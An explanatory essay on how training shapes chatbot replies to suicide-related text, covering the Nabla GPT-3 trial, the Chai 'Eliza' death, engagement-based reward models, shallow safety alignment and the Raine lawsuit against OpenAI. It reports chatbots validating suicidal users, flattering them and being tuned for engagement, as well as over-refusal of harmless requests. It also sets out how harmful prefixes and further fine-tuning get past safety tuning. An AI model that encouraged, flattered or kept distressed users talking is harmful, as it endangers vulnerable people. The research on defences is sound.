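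Recent recipes are even more complicated, and it is hard to say which model in them is the "starting model". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes some leading models that go through many rounds of training, and others for which developers train several specialists and then teach a single model to imitate them all. The formula can't give a failure rate for any actual chatbot, but it is still a good guide to the direction of change. A reply becomes rarer when training scores it lower, and replies that were likely to begin with are harder to suppress.

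### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a different account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that later training picks out one of the characters a base model can simulate, called the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, the base model continued the pact story as its narrator and the two friends, while the tuned model responds as the Assistant, a character who has read the story.

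Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, treat each training example as evidence about who this character is. If the model learns to give a certain reply, it also becomes more like the sort of person who would give it. This makes the manner of a safety reply important. Training a model to brush off distressed users with a stock sentence might teach it to avoid a dangerous subject, but it might also make the Assistant colder in other conversations. (They don't test this case.)

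Their best evidence comes from training that had unintended effects. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express a desire to harm people, although nothing in the training data did so. The effect disappeared when researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code explicitly. The code was the same, but writing it on request no longer suggested a malicious author. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

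Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving as the Assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved models away from the Assistant end of this direction and made them behave less like the Assistant. This is worrying because conversations about suicide are likely to be emotional.

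*Story Imprinting* (2026) adds evidence from fiction. It found that fine-tuning models only on third-person stories about human characters could transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant. A model's handling of fiction and its behaviour as an assistant are therefore evidently connected. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that information about emotion is as easy to read from the internal activity of base models as from that of tuned ones, and presents this as further support. This is weaker evidence, because on most accounts of tuning, some knowledge of emotion would come from pretraining anyway.

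If tuning only selected a character, a tuned model should behave like a base model whenever that character is absent. Marks and colleagues find that this is mostly true. Without chat markers, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a computer file. In one exception, also without chat markers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given the opening lines of instructions for a biological weapon.

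They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant the assistant would get a harmless probability question, and tails meant it would get a request to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. Across variants of this test, its base model was usually close to an even split.

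So the model shows some of the Assistant's caution even in text that the Assistant isn't writing. It's unclear whether it would do so when continuing the researcher's bare page, because these examples involve mass harm, and a quiet scene between two friends has much weaker signs of danger.

The rival accounts differ over what drives the output besides the Assistant's character. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine and all the goals belong to the characters it runs. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate "router" view holds that training may produce a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. If a company trained its model to keep users engaged, this mechanism might select an agreeable companion for someone in despair, even though no character intended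 harm.

Other accounts add another layer of simulation. The Assistant may be a part played by some other human-like character, or it may be a character in a larger story the model is telling. In the second case, even a helpful character can come to a bad end because the plot leads there. This possibility is closest to the suicide-pact example, because a long, hopeless conversation also has a plot.

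A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* suggests another possibility, that a model has machinery for simulating authors and separate circuits that fix its own identity. On this view, heavier reinforcement learning would distort the existing character instead of switching to a new one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is. They note that tuned models have some internal features that base models lack, under 1% in one study, and that these often relate to refusal. Persona selection probably explains much of an assistant's manner, but its refusals may depend partly on something new learned during tuning.

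### What the assistant could reply

Both accounts explain how training can favour one reply over another, but not which reply developers should favour. The sender included no question with the page, so the assistant has to guess what they want. Each of the main options can go wrong in ways that depend on who the sender is.

| Reply | If the sender is in danger | If the sender is a novelist |
| --- | --- | --- |
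| Refusal | Closes the conversation without asking about safety | Withholds harmless help |
| Crisis response | Can sound like a form letter and end the disclosure | Ignores the writing and treats the author as a patient |
| Careful literary answer | Can mistake a disclosure for fiction | Can soften the scene more than the author wants |
| Plain continuation | Can supply the other voice in the pact | Can include details that endanger later readers |

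Refusals are the easiest replies to train and check, which may be why early assistants overused them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes chatbots from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a computer process, apparently because of the word "kill". The book attributes such failures to developers' choices about data and system prompts as well as to the training method.

Developers might still prefer a crisis response to a plain continuation because misjudging a sender in danger could be far worse than misjudging a novelist. Suppose that continuing the story for someone in danger is 1,000 times as bad as sending a novelist an unnecessary crisis response. The crisis response then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that the sender is in danger is above 1 in 1,001. Even if 99 out of 100 senders were novelists, it would be the better choice by a wide margin. The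 ratio of 1,000 is invented, but a ratio of 100 would still put the threshold at only about 1%.

The calculation assumes that crisis responses work and that unnecessary ones do no lasting damage. A writer who gets a helpline number with every dark chapter may stop reading the numbers, even when they need one. Someone who used a story to bring up suicide or self-harm indirectly may also withdraw if the reply ignores the story.

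A careful literary answer avoids some of these problems. It could discuss what the friends want from each other, suggest how the scene could include doubt or an interruption, and leave out any means of suicide. It could also ask directly whether any of this is close to how the writer feels, and mention where to find help. The question takes a novelist a few seconds to answer, and according to the NIMH guidance described earlier, asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. When a page comes with no instruction, this combination looks better than any of the four replies alone.

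It is also the hardest of them to get right. The assistant has to judge what a scene may contain and notice an evasive answer to its question. Over several exchanges, literary help can turn into simply continuing the story, as the user keeps asking for the next paragraph. Transluce, a research organisation, has measured how readily current assistants write fiction of this kind.

OpenAI's policy allows such an answer. The company gives self-harm instructions as an example of harm that an assistant could cause by doing as it is told. For certain categories of request, its models must either refuse or give a "safe completion", the company's term for a reply that helps as far as it safely can. OpenAI's *updating model spec with teen protections* also describes guiding its models to take extra care with under-18s over self-harm, suicide and some kinds of role-play. A page that calls for writing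 advice when an adult sends it may need a more protective reply when a fifteen-year-old does.

In preference training, raters compare replies to the pact story but usually don't know who sent it, so the reward model learns the same ranking for a novelist and a person in danger. Developers can train the assistant to respond differently to the two only by adding details about the sender's situation to the training conversations, such as an earlier message about a publisher's deadline or about not having slept for a week.

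## Two early chatbots with little safety tuning, 2020 and 2023

GPT-3 had none of this later training when Nabla, a French health-technology company, tested it as a medical assistant in October 2020. In one test, the model told a simulated patient to go ahead with suicide. In 2023, a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a character on the app Chai. Chai's developers had trained their model further, but largely to keep users talking.

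### Nabla's trial of GPT-3

An engineer, a doctor and a product manager at Nabla wrote up the trial in *Doctor GPT-3* (Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire). The paper describes six tasks, ordered roughly from least to most medically sensitive: booking appointments, checking insurance, mental health support, medical documentation, answering medical questions, and diagnosis. OpenAI warned in its guidelines that healthcare was a high-stakes use and listed diagnosing medical or psychiatric conditions as unsupported.

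Nabla's team gave GPT-3 each task by writing text for it to continue. For the insurance task, they gave it a four-page table of benefits and asked two questions. GPT-3 found the charge for an X-ray but couldn't add up the charges for several examinations. Nabla published pictures of the mental health conversations but not the text that came before them, so it is unclear whether that text introduced a doctor, a friend or nobody in particular.

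According to The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020), a mock patient told GPT-3 that they felt very bad and asked whether they should kill themselves. GPT-3 answered that they should. In a similar test, a mock patient wrote that they felt sad and didn't know what to do, and GPT-3 advised them to take a walk, see a friend and recycle old gadgets.

Nabla didn't investigate why the model gave the first reply, but a base model continues a dialogue with whatever usually follows such words. People often ask "should I?" when they have half decided to apologise, see a doctor or change jobs, and a short, encouraging yes is a very common answer. The patient's question also appears in dark jokes, cruel forum threads and fiction, where some of the answers agree. Unless the earlier text made it clear that a caring professional was replying, all of these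 kinds of answer remained plausible.

Riera and colleagues blamed GPT-3's poor results on its lack of medical expertise. This explanation fits one of the diagnosis tests, in which GPT-3 missed a blood clot in the lung, but it hardly fits the reply about suicide. Nobody needs medical training to answer that question safely, and GPT-3's advice to see a friend shows that it could produce a kinder reply. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at Facebook, cited the trial to support his view that scaling up language models would not lead to intelligent machines (The Next Web, 2020). The suicide exchange is weak evidence for that view too, because GPT-3's problem there was a lack of training that made the kinder reply reliably more likely, rather than a lack of intelligence.

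It is also unclear how likely the dangerous reply was. In another of Nabla's tests, GPT-3 gave two opposite answers to the same input at a temperature of 0.9, but always gave the same answer at 0. Nabla doesn't give the temperature for the suicide exchange or the number of attempts, so the single published exchange could show either an unlikely reply or the most likely one. An unlikely reply with a 5% chance at a temperature of 1 would have about a 4% chance at 0.9 and would never appear at 0, while the most likely reply would appear every time at 0.

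The team also tried settings that penalise repeated words and subjects. GPT-3 seemed friendlier and more empathic with the penalties on, and cold without them. A setting unrelated to safety can evidently make a chatbot sound warm, so a warm tone is weak evidence that it will handle a crisis well.

According to The Register, Nabla built the chatbot for mock scenarios and never intended it for production use. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Reported as Unviable in Medical Tasks by Healthcare Firm*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, lists the system as "deployed by none", and the database's editors later downgraded the entry from an incident to an issue. The entry still lists Nabla's customers as the harmed party, although no customer took part in the exchange.

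Riera and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help in real-time healthcare, and they preferred models trained for single tasks. They thought GPT-3 could still cheer up tired doctors with small talk. Nabla later offered Copilot, an assistant that helps clinicians with paperwork, according to a press report reposted by Kowatek. Patients in distress don't need to talk to a tool of that kind, but there is no evidence that the suicide exchange led to the product.

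### Eliza and the death of a Belgian man

Nabla's write-up compares GPT-3 with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used fixed rules to answer people, mostly by rephrasing their own words. ELIZA's designers controlled every possible reply. The default character on Chai, an app where users talk to characters such as friends, mentors and fictional figures, was also called Eliza, and users had made several others with the same name. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) points out that the app was not marketed for mental health.

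The Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the man's death on 28 March 2023 in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023). The title is his widow's view of what caused his death. The newspaper uses the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire for the couple. Pierre was in his thirties, worked as a health researcher and had two young children.

La Libre had access to the saved conversations and interviewed Claire for about two hours. Eliza's replies almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning, never contradicted him and seemed to feed his fears about the climate. Some contained false statements about his family, and others expressed love and jealousy. Pierre suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. When he wrote about suicide, the chatbot stayed in character and did not try to dissuade him. It was playing a devoted companion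 to a real person, which is the danger the suicide-pact story illustrates.

The conversations can't show what Pierre would have done without the chatbot, so they can't establish whether it caused his death. Claire is convinced that he would still be alive without it, and a psychiatrist who saw him from time to time agrees. Their judgment deserves weight because they both knew him. Claire also described a decline that began about two years earlier, when he became preoccupied with climate change, put his doctorate aside and withdrew from his family. About a year before his death, well before he found Eliza, she urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

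Someone whose condition is getting worse may also turn to a chatbot more often, so his intense use over those six weeks could partly have been a symptom. The conversations may well have contributed to his death, but the published evidence doesn't show how much. Whatever their effect, the replies fell far short of the clinical standard for a crisis response.

In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, Lovens (2023) interviewed Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who had put La Libre in touch with the family. She inferred from Eliza's exclamation marks and casual, human-sounding phrases that someone was using the chatbot to amuse themselves at Pierre's expense. But she had also found that the platform's rules barred developers from typing replies in real time, though they could supply sample dialogue. A language model trained on fiction writes exclamations and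 complaints about work without any help, so these clues aren't evidence of a hidden person.

The chatbot was built on GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use, The Brussels Times reported. La Libre's first report had wrongly said that the chatbot used ChatGPT technology. Chai had trained GPT-J further, and Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice that it wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI, because Chai itself had worked to make the model "more emotional, fun and engaging."

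### Training for longer conversations

Chai had published an account of that work in the same month. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages modelled on InstructGPT. The team began by fine-tuning the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on novels and other literature, which made its replies more captivating than the bland ones it gave after training on ordinary conversations. In the terms used for the pact story, this training makes the model more likely to treat what it reads, including a message from someone in despair, as the opening of a novel.

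Chai then trained a reward model, built on the much smaller GPT-2, with data from 50 million partial conversations. The model learned from what users did, rather than from people comparing replies as InstructGPT's had. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking and as bad if it came at the very end of the conversation. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a new one, and a third combined the two.

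In the live app, GPT-J generated four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score. Chai's founders told Vice that they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method in the paper does not change GPT-J's weights at this stage, and Irvine and colleagues describe it as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

They tested three versions of the reward model on separate groups of new users for thirty days, against a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

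| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13. The day 30 figures have margins of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points. In another experiment, using a reward model trained on 24 million replies made conversations about 50% longer than having none. Irvine and colleagues put the largest gain from their whole approach at 70%. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four made conversations about another 14% longer, but Chai kept to four because of cost and delay.

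The method worked as intended, but it does not measure safety. Suppose a user writes about wanting to die and the chatbot replies with care and a helpline number. If the user closes the app to make the call, that reply counts as a failure in the training data. Nearly every reply will count as a success if the user instead stays up all night talking to a character who agrees that life is hopeless.

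Choosing the best of four replies can greatly magnify such a preference. Suppose that 30% of the model's draft replies to this user are crisis responses (an invented figure). If the reward model always scores them below the alternatives, the user sees one only when all four drafts are crisis responses:

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, or less than 1% of the time

If it always scores them higher, the user sees one whenever at least one of the four drafts is a crisis response:

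1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, or about 76% of the time

The drafts and the selection method are the same in both cases, and only the scores differ. Choosing by Chai's scores would not always have selected the worse reply. A direct, caring question about suicide might have scored well because it prompts the user to reply. Irvine and colleagues did not test conversations about suicide, and it is not known which version of the model Pierre used, so their findings can't be used to explain his conversations.

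Their measure of length also leaves out the longest conversations, whose users may have come to depend on the app most. Of 531,044 conversations on Chai on 25 October 2022, half had ten or fewer messages, but about 1 in 1,000 had more than 5,000. The researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, which is a reasonable statistical choice because such extremes make an average unstable.

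### Chai's safety measures

A month later, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues tested whether safer chatbots would keep fewer users (*Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, 2023). Chai let users rewrite the chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained one model on all of these edits and another only on those that passed a safety filter. The model trained on all the edits raised 30-day retention by 27.6% over a baseline, and the filtered one by 20.6%. Blocking unsafe messages while the first model was in use raised its gain to 34.5%, the best result. Moderation could therefore help a company keep users, though the paper gives no margins of error.

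This test measured "safety" narrowly. The filter's listed categories covered hate, sexual content and violence but not self-harm, and a separate toxic-language detector scored the results. A gently worded reply that encourages someone to die could pass both, much as a gentle version of the pact story would probably have passed the toxicity tests of 2020.

After Pierre's death, Chai added a safeguard specifically for suicide. Co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on a notice that would appear under the chat when a user brought up something unsafe. He supplied a picture of a character's reply with a suicide hotline. Such a notice can show a user a helpline, but it doesn't change what the model writes. When Vice's reporters tried the app, it still provided very harmful information about suicide when they explicitly asked for it.

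In June 2023, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues described broader measures in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*. Before a new character went live, Chai ran thousands of past conversations through it and rejected the character if an automatic classifier found its replies unsafe. Lu and colleagues measured progress by the share of words in users' conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe words, including words about self-harm. The share fell after major updates, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. But this measure may well penalize a crisis response that asks directly about suicide, and it may miss a reply that encourages suicide in gentle language.

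In an April 2025 letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2025), US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch asked Chai for a timeline of its safety measures and any evidence that they worked. As of November 2026, Chai's *Safety Center* describes a much stricter system. The app is for adults only and uses age checks. Software scans every user message for self-harm content, and if it finds any, the system refuses to reply or substitutes a safer reply. Users who say they intend to harm themselves also get a notice about crisis services. The page gives no figures on how often the scan misses someone, or on what happens in long conversations where the risk is only implied.

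Pierre's conversations therefore can't show how Chai would respond today, and Nabla's trial shows even less about current assistants, which have had extensive safety tuning that GPT-3 lacked. Chai's engagement experiment is more relevant to current products, because any company can still train a chatbot on signs that users want to keep talking. Unless the company also scores replies for safety, that training does not favor replies that send someone away to get help.

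## Experiments on how far into a reply safety tuning reaches

Safety tuning can make harmful replies very rare without changing how the model would continue one that had already begun. This is hard to see in the tuning formula, which gives a single probability for the whole reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined the tokens separately and found that tuning had mainly changed the first few. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

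### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B from Meta and Gemma-7B from Google, each in a base and a tuned version. They took 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and collected a harmful answer to each from a model without working safeguards. They then ran every answer through both versions and compared the probabilities that the two gave for the next token at each position. The measure is the KL divergence again, this time for one position:

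difference at position k = Σ p_tuned(token) × log(p_tuned(token) / p_base(token)), summed over every possible next token

In a version of the pact story with invented numbers, the reply can open only with "I", which begins a crisis response, or "They", which continues the scene. The base model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 and the tuned model gives it 0.95, so the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is about 2 nats. After the reply has continued the scene for twenty tokens, the next token either carries the pact forward or turns away from it. If tuning has raised the probability of turning away only from 0.40 to 0.45, the divergence at that token is about 0.005 nats.

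Both real pairs of models showed this pattern, with much larger differences over the first few tokens than later on. The pattern isn't specific to safety. As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, Lin and colleagues had already found that base and tuned models differ less as a text gets longer.

The tuned models also began nearly all their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2 began 96.1% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues therefore started the base models' replies with these phrases and let the models write the rest. The table shows how often the completed replies were harmful.

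| Opening given to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The tuned versions, without the added apology, gave harmful answers in 0% and 2.1% of cases. Starting a base model's reply with a five-word apology therefore reduced harmful answers nearly as much as safety tuning did. People who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. The rates are probably a little low, because GPT-4 rated harm from 1 to 5 and only answers rated 5 counted as harmful.

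Qi and colleagues give no separate figure for suicide, and their result may not fully apply to it, because "I'm so sorry you're hurting" doesn't commit the writer to declining the way "I cannot fulfill" does. It could open a crisis response or equally be the other friend's next line in the story.

### Why a bad start tends to continue

The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder | harmful opening)

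If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the product is 0.0009, and the model will look very safe to a tester who samples whole replies. Tuning can achieve this by lowering only the first factor.

The second factor was high. When a reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama-2 went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens it did so in 57.0%. Someone may set up a harmful opening deliberately, but ordinary sampling can also produce one by drawing an unlikely first word.

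Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write model replies for supervised fine-tuning don't write ones that start to help with something harmful and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening for the training to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. With the usual next-token loss, each training step raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, 1 − p is 0.95. If a word in the middle already has a probability of 0.98, 1 − p is only 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing there. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had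 offered a similar explanation.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on two base Llama models, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both the refusals and the harmful answers, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening and stayed up. But their proof assumes probabilities close to 1. They defend the lower measured values by arguing that about 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, but at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why tuning affects the opening words more, but probably not the full size of the effect.

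### Training models to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half of the time, the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and only the refusal counted towards the loss. Each batch mixed 16 of these examples with 64 harmless requests, which were paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

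| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Harmful result, original Llama-2 | After recovery training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's other abilities changed little. In a general test of instruction-following, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, some up and some down.

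Recovery training helped less against other kinds of deliberate attack, one of which still succeeded in 18.4% of cases, down from 36.5%. Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's co-authors, thinks deeper tuning is necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences, according to Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

In these examples, the model breaks off mid-sentence and refuses. That stops the harmful text, but in a conversation about suicide, someone in despair who has just read several lines of agreement would then get a sudden, impersonal rejection. The same method could presumably teach a model to break off and respond with care, though Qi and colleagues trained only for refusals.

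Further training can also easily weaken shallow safety tuning, even when the new training data is harmless. Companies often train existing models further for their own purposes. The tuned Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of dialogues, and to 15.4% after training on database queries. Gemma's rate hardly changed. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens of the reply, Llama-2's rate was only 3.2% in both cases. The summaries were nearly as good as without the penalty, but in a third experiment, on school maths, the penalty cut accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. A company that turns an open model into a companion app could weaken the model's safety without noticing.

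### Tests on newer models

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in a wider range of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Models that refused nearly all harmful requests at the start of a reply refused fewer than 10% once the reply contained 25 harmful tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant at first, but it refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens.

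Recovery training also worked less well as the harmful beginning got longer. After 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time. Qi and colleagues had used harmful beginnings of at most 100 tokens, which may partly explain this. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training moves the point of failure further into the reply without removing it.

A recovery counted only if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens. A model that stopped writing the pact scene and asked whether the user was safe would have failed this test, so the method could understate recovery in conversations about suicide.

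Zhang and colleagues' more hopeful result is that a harmful reply can be detected from the model's internal activity even while the model continues writing it. They inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through the reply, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at those markers. The classifier separated harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy. When used to halt replies, it caught nearly all the harmful ones up to 2,500 tokens in, with few false alarms on ordinary tasks. However, the study used general sets of harmful requests, not quiet fiction like the pact story.

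Lyu and colleagues object to the emphasis on depth. A reply can stay safe for a long time and still turn harmful, and the model then tends to continue in that direction. They want developers to train models to return from harmful text wherever it appears, and they offer a first version of such training. Their objection fits the pact story well, because a reply that opens as safe literary help can drift into continuing the scene much later.

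### Reasoning before the reply

A reasoning model can recognize danger while writing its reasoning, before it starts the reply. But that reasoning is also text that the model continues. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about harmful requests. When that reasoning came from the least safe model, the average share of safe answers from four related models fell from 58% to 37%. The share for Qwen3-4B, which is from a different family, fell from 95% to 77%.

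Peng and colleagues then trained two models to recover from flawed reasoning. Some harmful requests came with reasoning that leaned towards helping, and some harmless ones came with reasoning that leaned towards refusing. The models earned a high reward only if they overrode this flawed start. Compared with standard reinforcement learning on the same requests, this raised safety scores by 12.3% on plainly harmful requests and helpfulness by 7.8% on harmless requests that look dangerous. The models did not get worse at maths. Training in both directions suits conversations about suicide better than training towards refusal alone, because automatically refusing someone who has mentioned suicide is also a failure.

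Two papers from late 2026 repeat the token-by-token comparison on models that write an assessment of the request before replying. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the difference between the versions with and without safety training is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision on how to reply, and then fades. The important choice has moved from the opening words to the assessment, which gives the model more text in which to get it right. But the fading difference suggests that if the model mistakes a real disclosure for fiction, little later in the reply would correct the error.

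*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that on safety prompts the tuned model differs greatly from the base model throughout both the reasoning and the answer, while on general prompts it differs little. This looks like deeper tuning, but the measure shows only that two models differ, not which is safer, as Qi and colleagues point out about their own results.

### Changing what the base model reads

All these methods try to override the base model's tendencies without removing them. Developers can instead change the training text that produces those tendencies. Maini and colleagues, who made a base model much safer by training it on rewritten web pages, also tested whether the benefit lasted through later training. They gave each model ordinary safety tuning, trained it a little more on school maths, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

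| Pretraining text | Harmful answers after the maths training |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that decline harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such things cause harm | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues reduced the rate to about 8% by also inserting a warning tag into unsafe passages. As the model writes, software can then discard continuations likely to lead to the tag. Adding the tag only during later tuning left the rate at about 30%, which supports their view that early changes last longer. The models were small, and the paper's examples of topics refused in the dialogues include physical harm but not suicide.

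*Beyond Safe Data* argues that cleaning the text can't be enough, because a model can combine harmless material into something harmful. Current practice lags behind this debate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal information, followed by separate safety training. It leaves filters for individual harms to the future and doesn't mention suicide.

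### Whether a filtered model would miss the signs

A filter that removes text about suicide also removes examples of how suicidal people write. A model trained without that text might be less likely to encourage suicide, but also less likely to recognize a remark about being a burden as a warning sign.

Studies of toxic language give this objection some support. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic pages made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. A light filter, which removed about 1% of one collection, lowered the model's score for identifying toxicity by only 0.5 and its score for producing toxic text by 1.9.

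Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from 4chan, an abusive online forum, to the training text of a small model. As the share of these posts rose from zero to a quarter, the model got steadily better at detecting toxicity. It also wrote more toxic text without intervention. When the researchers adjusted its internal activity to steer it away from toxicity, however, it wrote less toxic text as the share rose, up to a point. Suicidal thinking is often harder to spot than toxic language, so a model may need more examples to recognise it.

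The best evidence against the objection comes from an experiment with medical knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions. Yet models with individual medical tokens filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. So a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows very little about.

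A crisis response requires more than a refusal. When the same kind of model tried to answer health questions, its answers were about a quarter as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's, and correct a tenth as often. A model filtered in this way for suicide content might refuse reliably and still be useless to the person writing to it.

One of Rathi and Radford's techniques may offer a compromise. The model reads the unwanted tokens as context, but the loss excludes them, so the model is never trained to produce them. Rathi and Radford note a possible drawback, that the model might still form some understanding of the subject, but this would be an advantage when the subject is suicide.

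The choice of pages also matters. Mendu and colleagues built a filter meant to drop pages that promote self-harm and keep recovery programmes and clinical guidance. It scored 0.88 for both precision and recall on self-inflicted harm, but those scores measure agreement with GPT-4 Omni's labels, which are unreliable on this subject. Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation made up 91% of the pages labelled harmful in this category. Some of those pages may be first-person accounts by people in distress, which are probably the most useful for learning to recognise risk.

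In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters the reports describe. They found a comparable side effect. The filters reduced harmful content but also reduced how well the data represented groups vulnerable to discrimination.

Nobody appears to have tested the objection on suicide itself. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same text, except that material about suicide would be removed for one of them, then give both the same safety tuning and compare how well they respond to indirect disclosures. Mendu and colleagues list training on their filtered data as future work. For now, the evidence favours a narrow filter that removes instructions and encouragement but keeps personal accounts, prevention leaflets and stories in which someone intervenes.

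## ChatGPT after the Raine lawsuit

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond supportively to people in distress. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The same day, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and over the next nine months it changed the model's training and the software around it.

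### The family's case and OpenAI's answer

Matthew and Maria Raine filed their complaint in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the family's lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), it alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made the Raines' son psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and eventually gave him instructions and encouragement. The claims include wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

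Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. The allegation concerns the product as well as the model. Even a well-trained model will sometimes write a dangerous reply, so a court may also have to consider what other safeguards could have stopped that reply from reaching a user.

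In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy, denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). OpenAI also cited messages in which he described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used ChatGPT. The company has given the court the full transcripts under seal and says the family quoted only selected parts of them, The Decoder reports. The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

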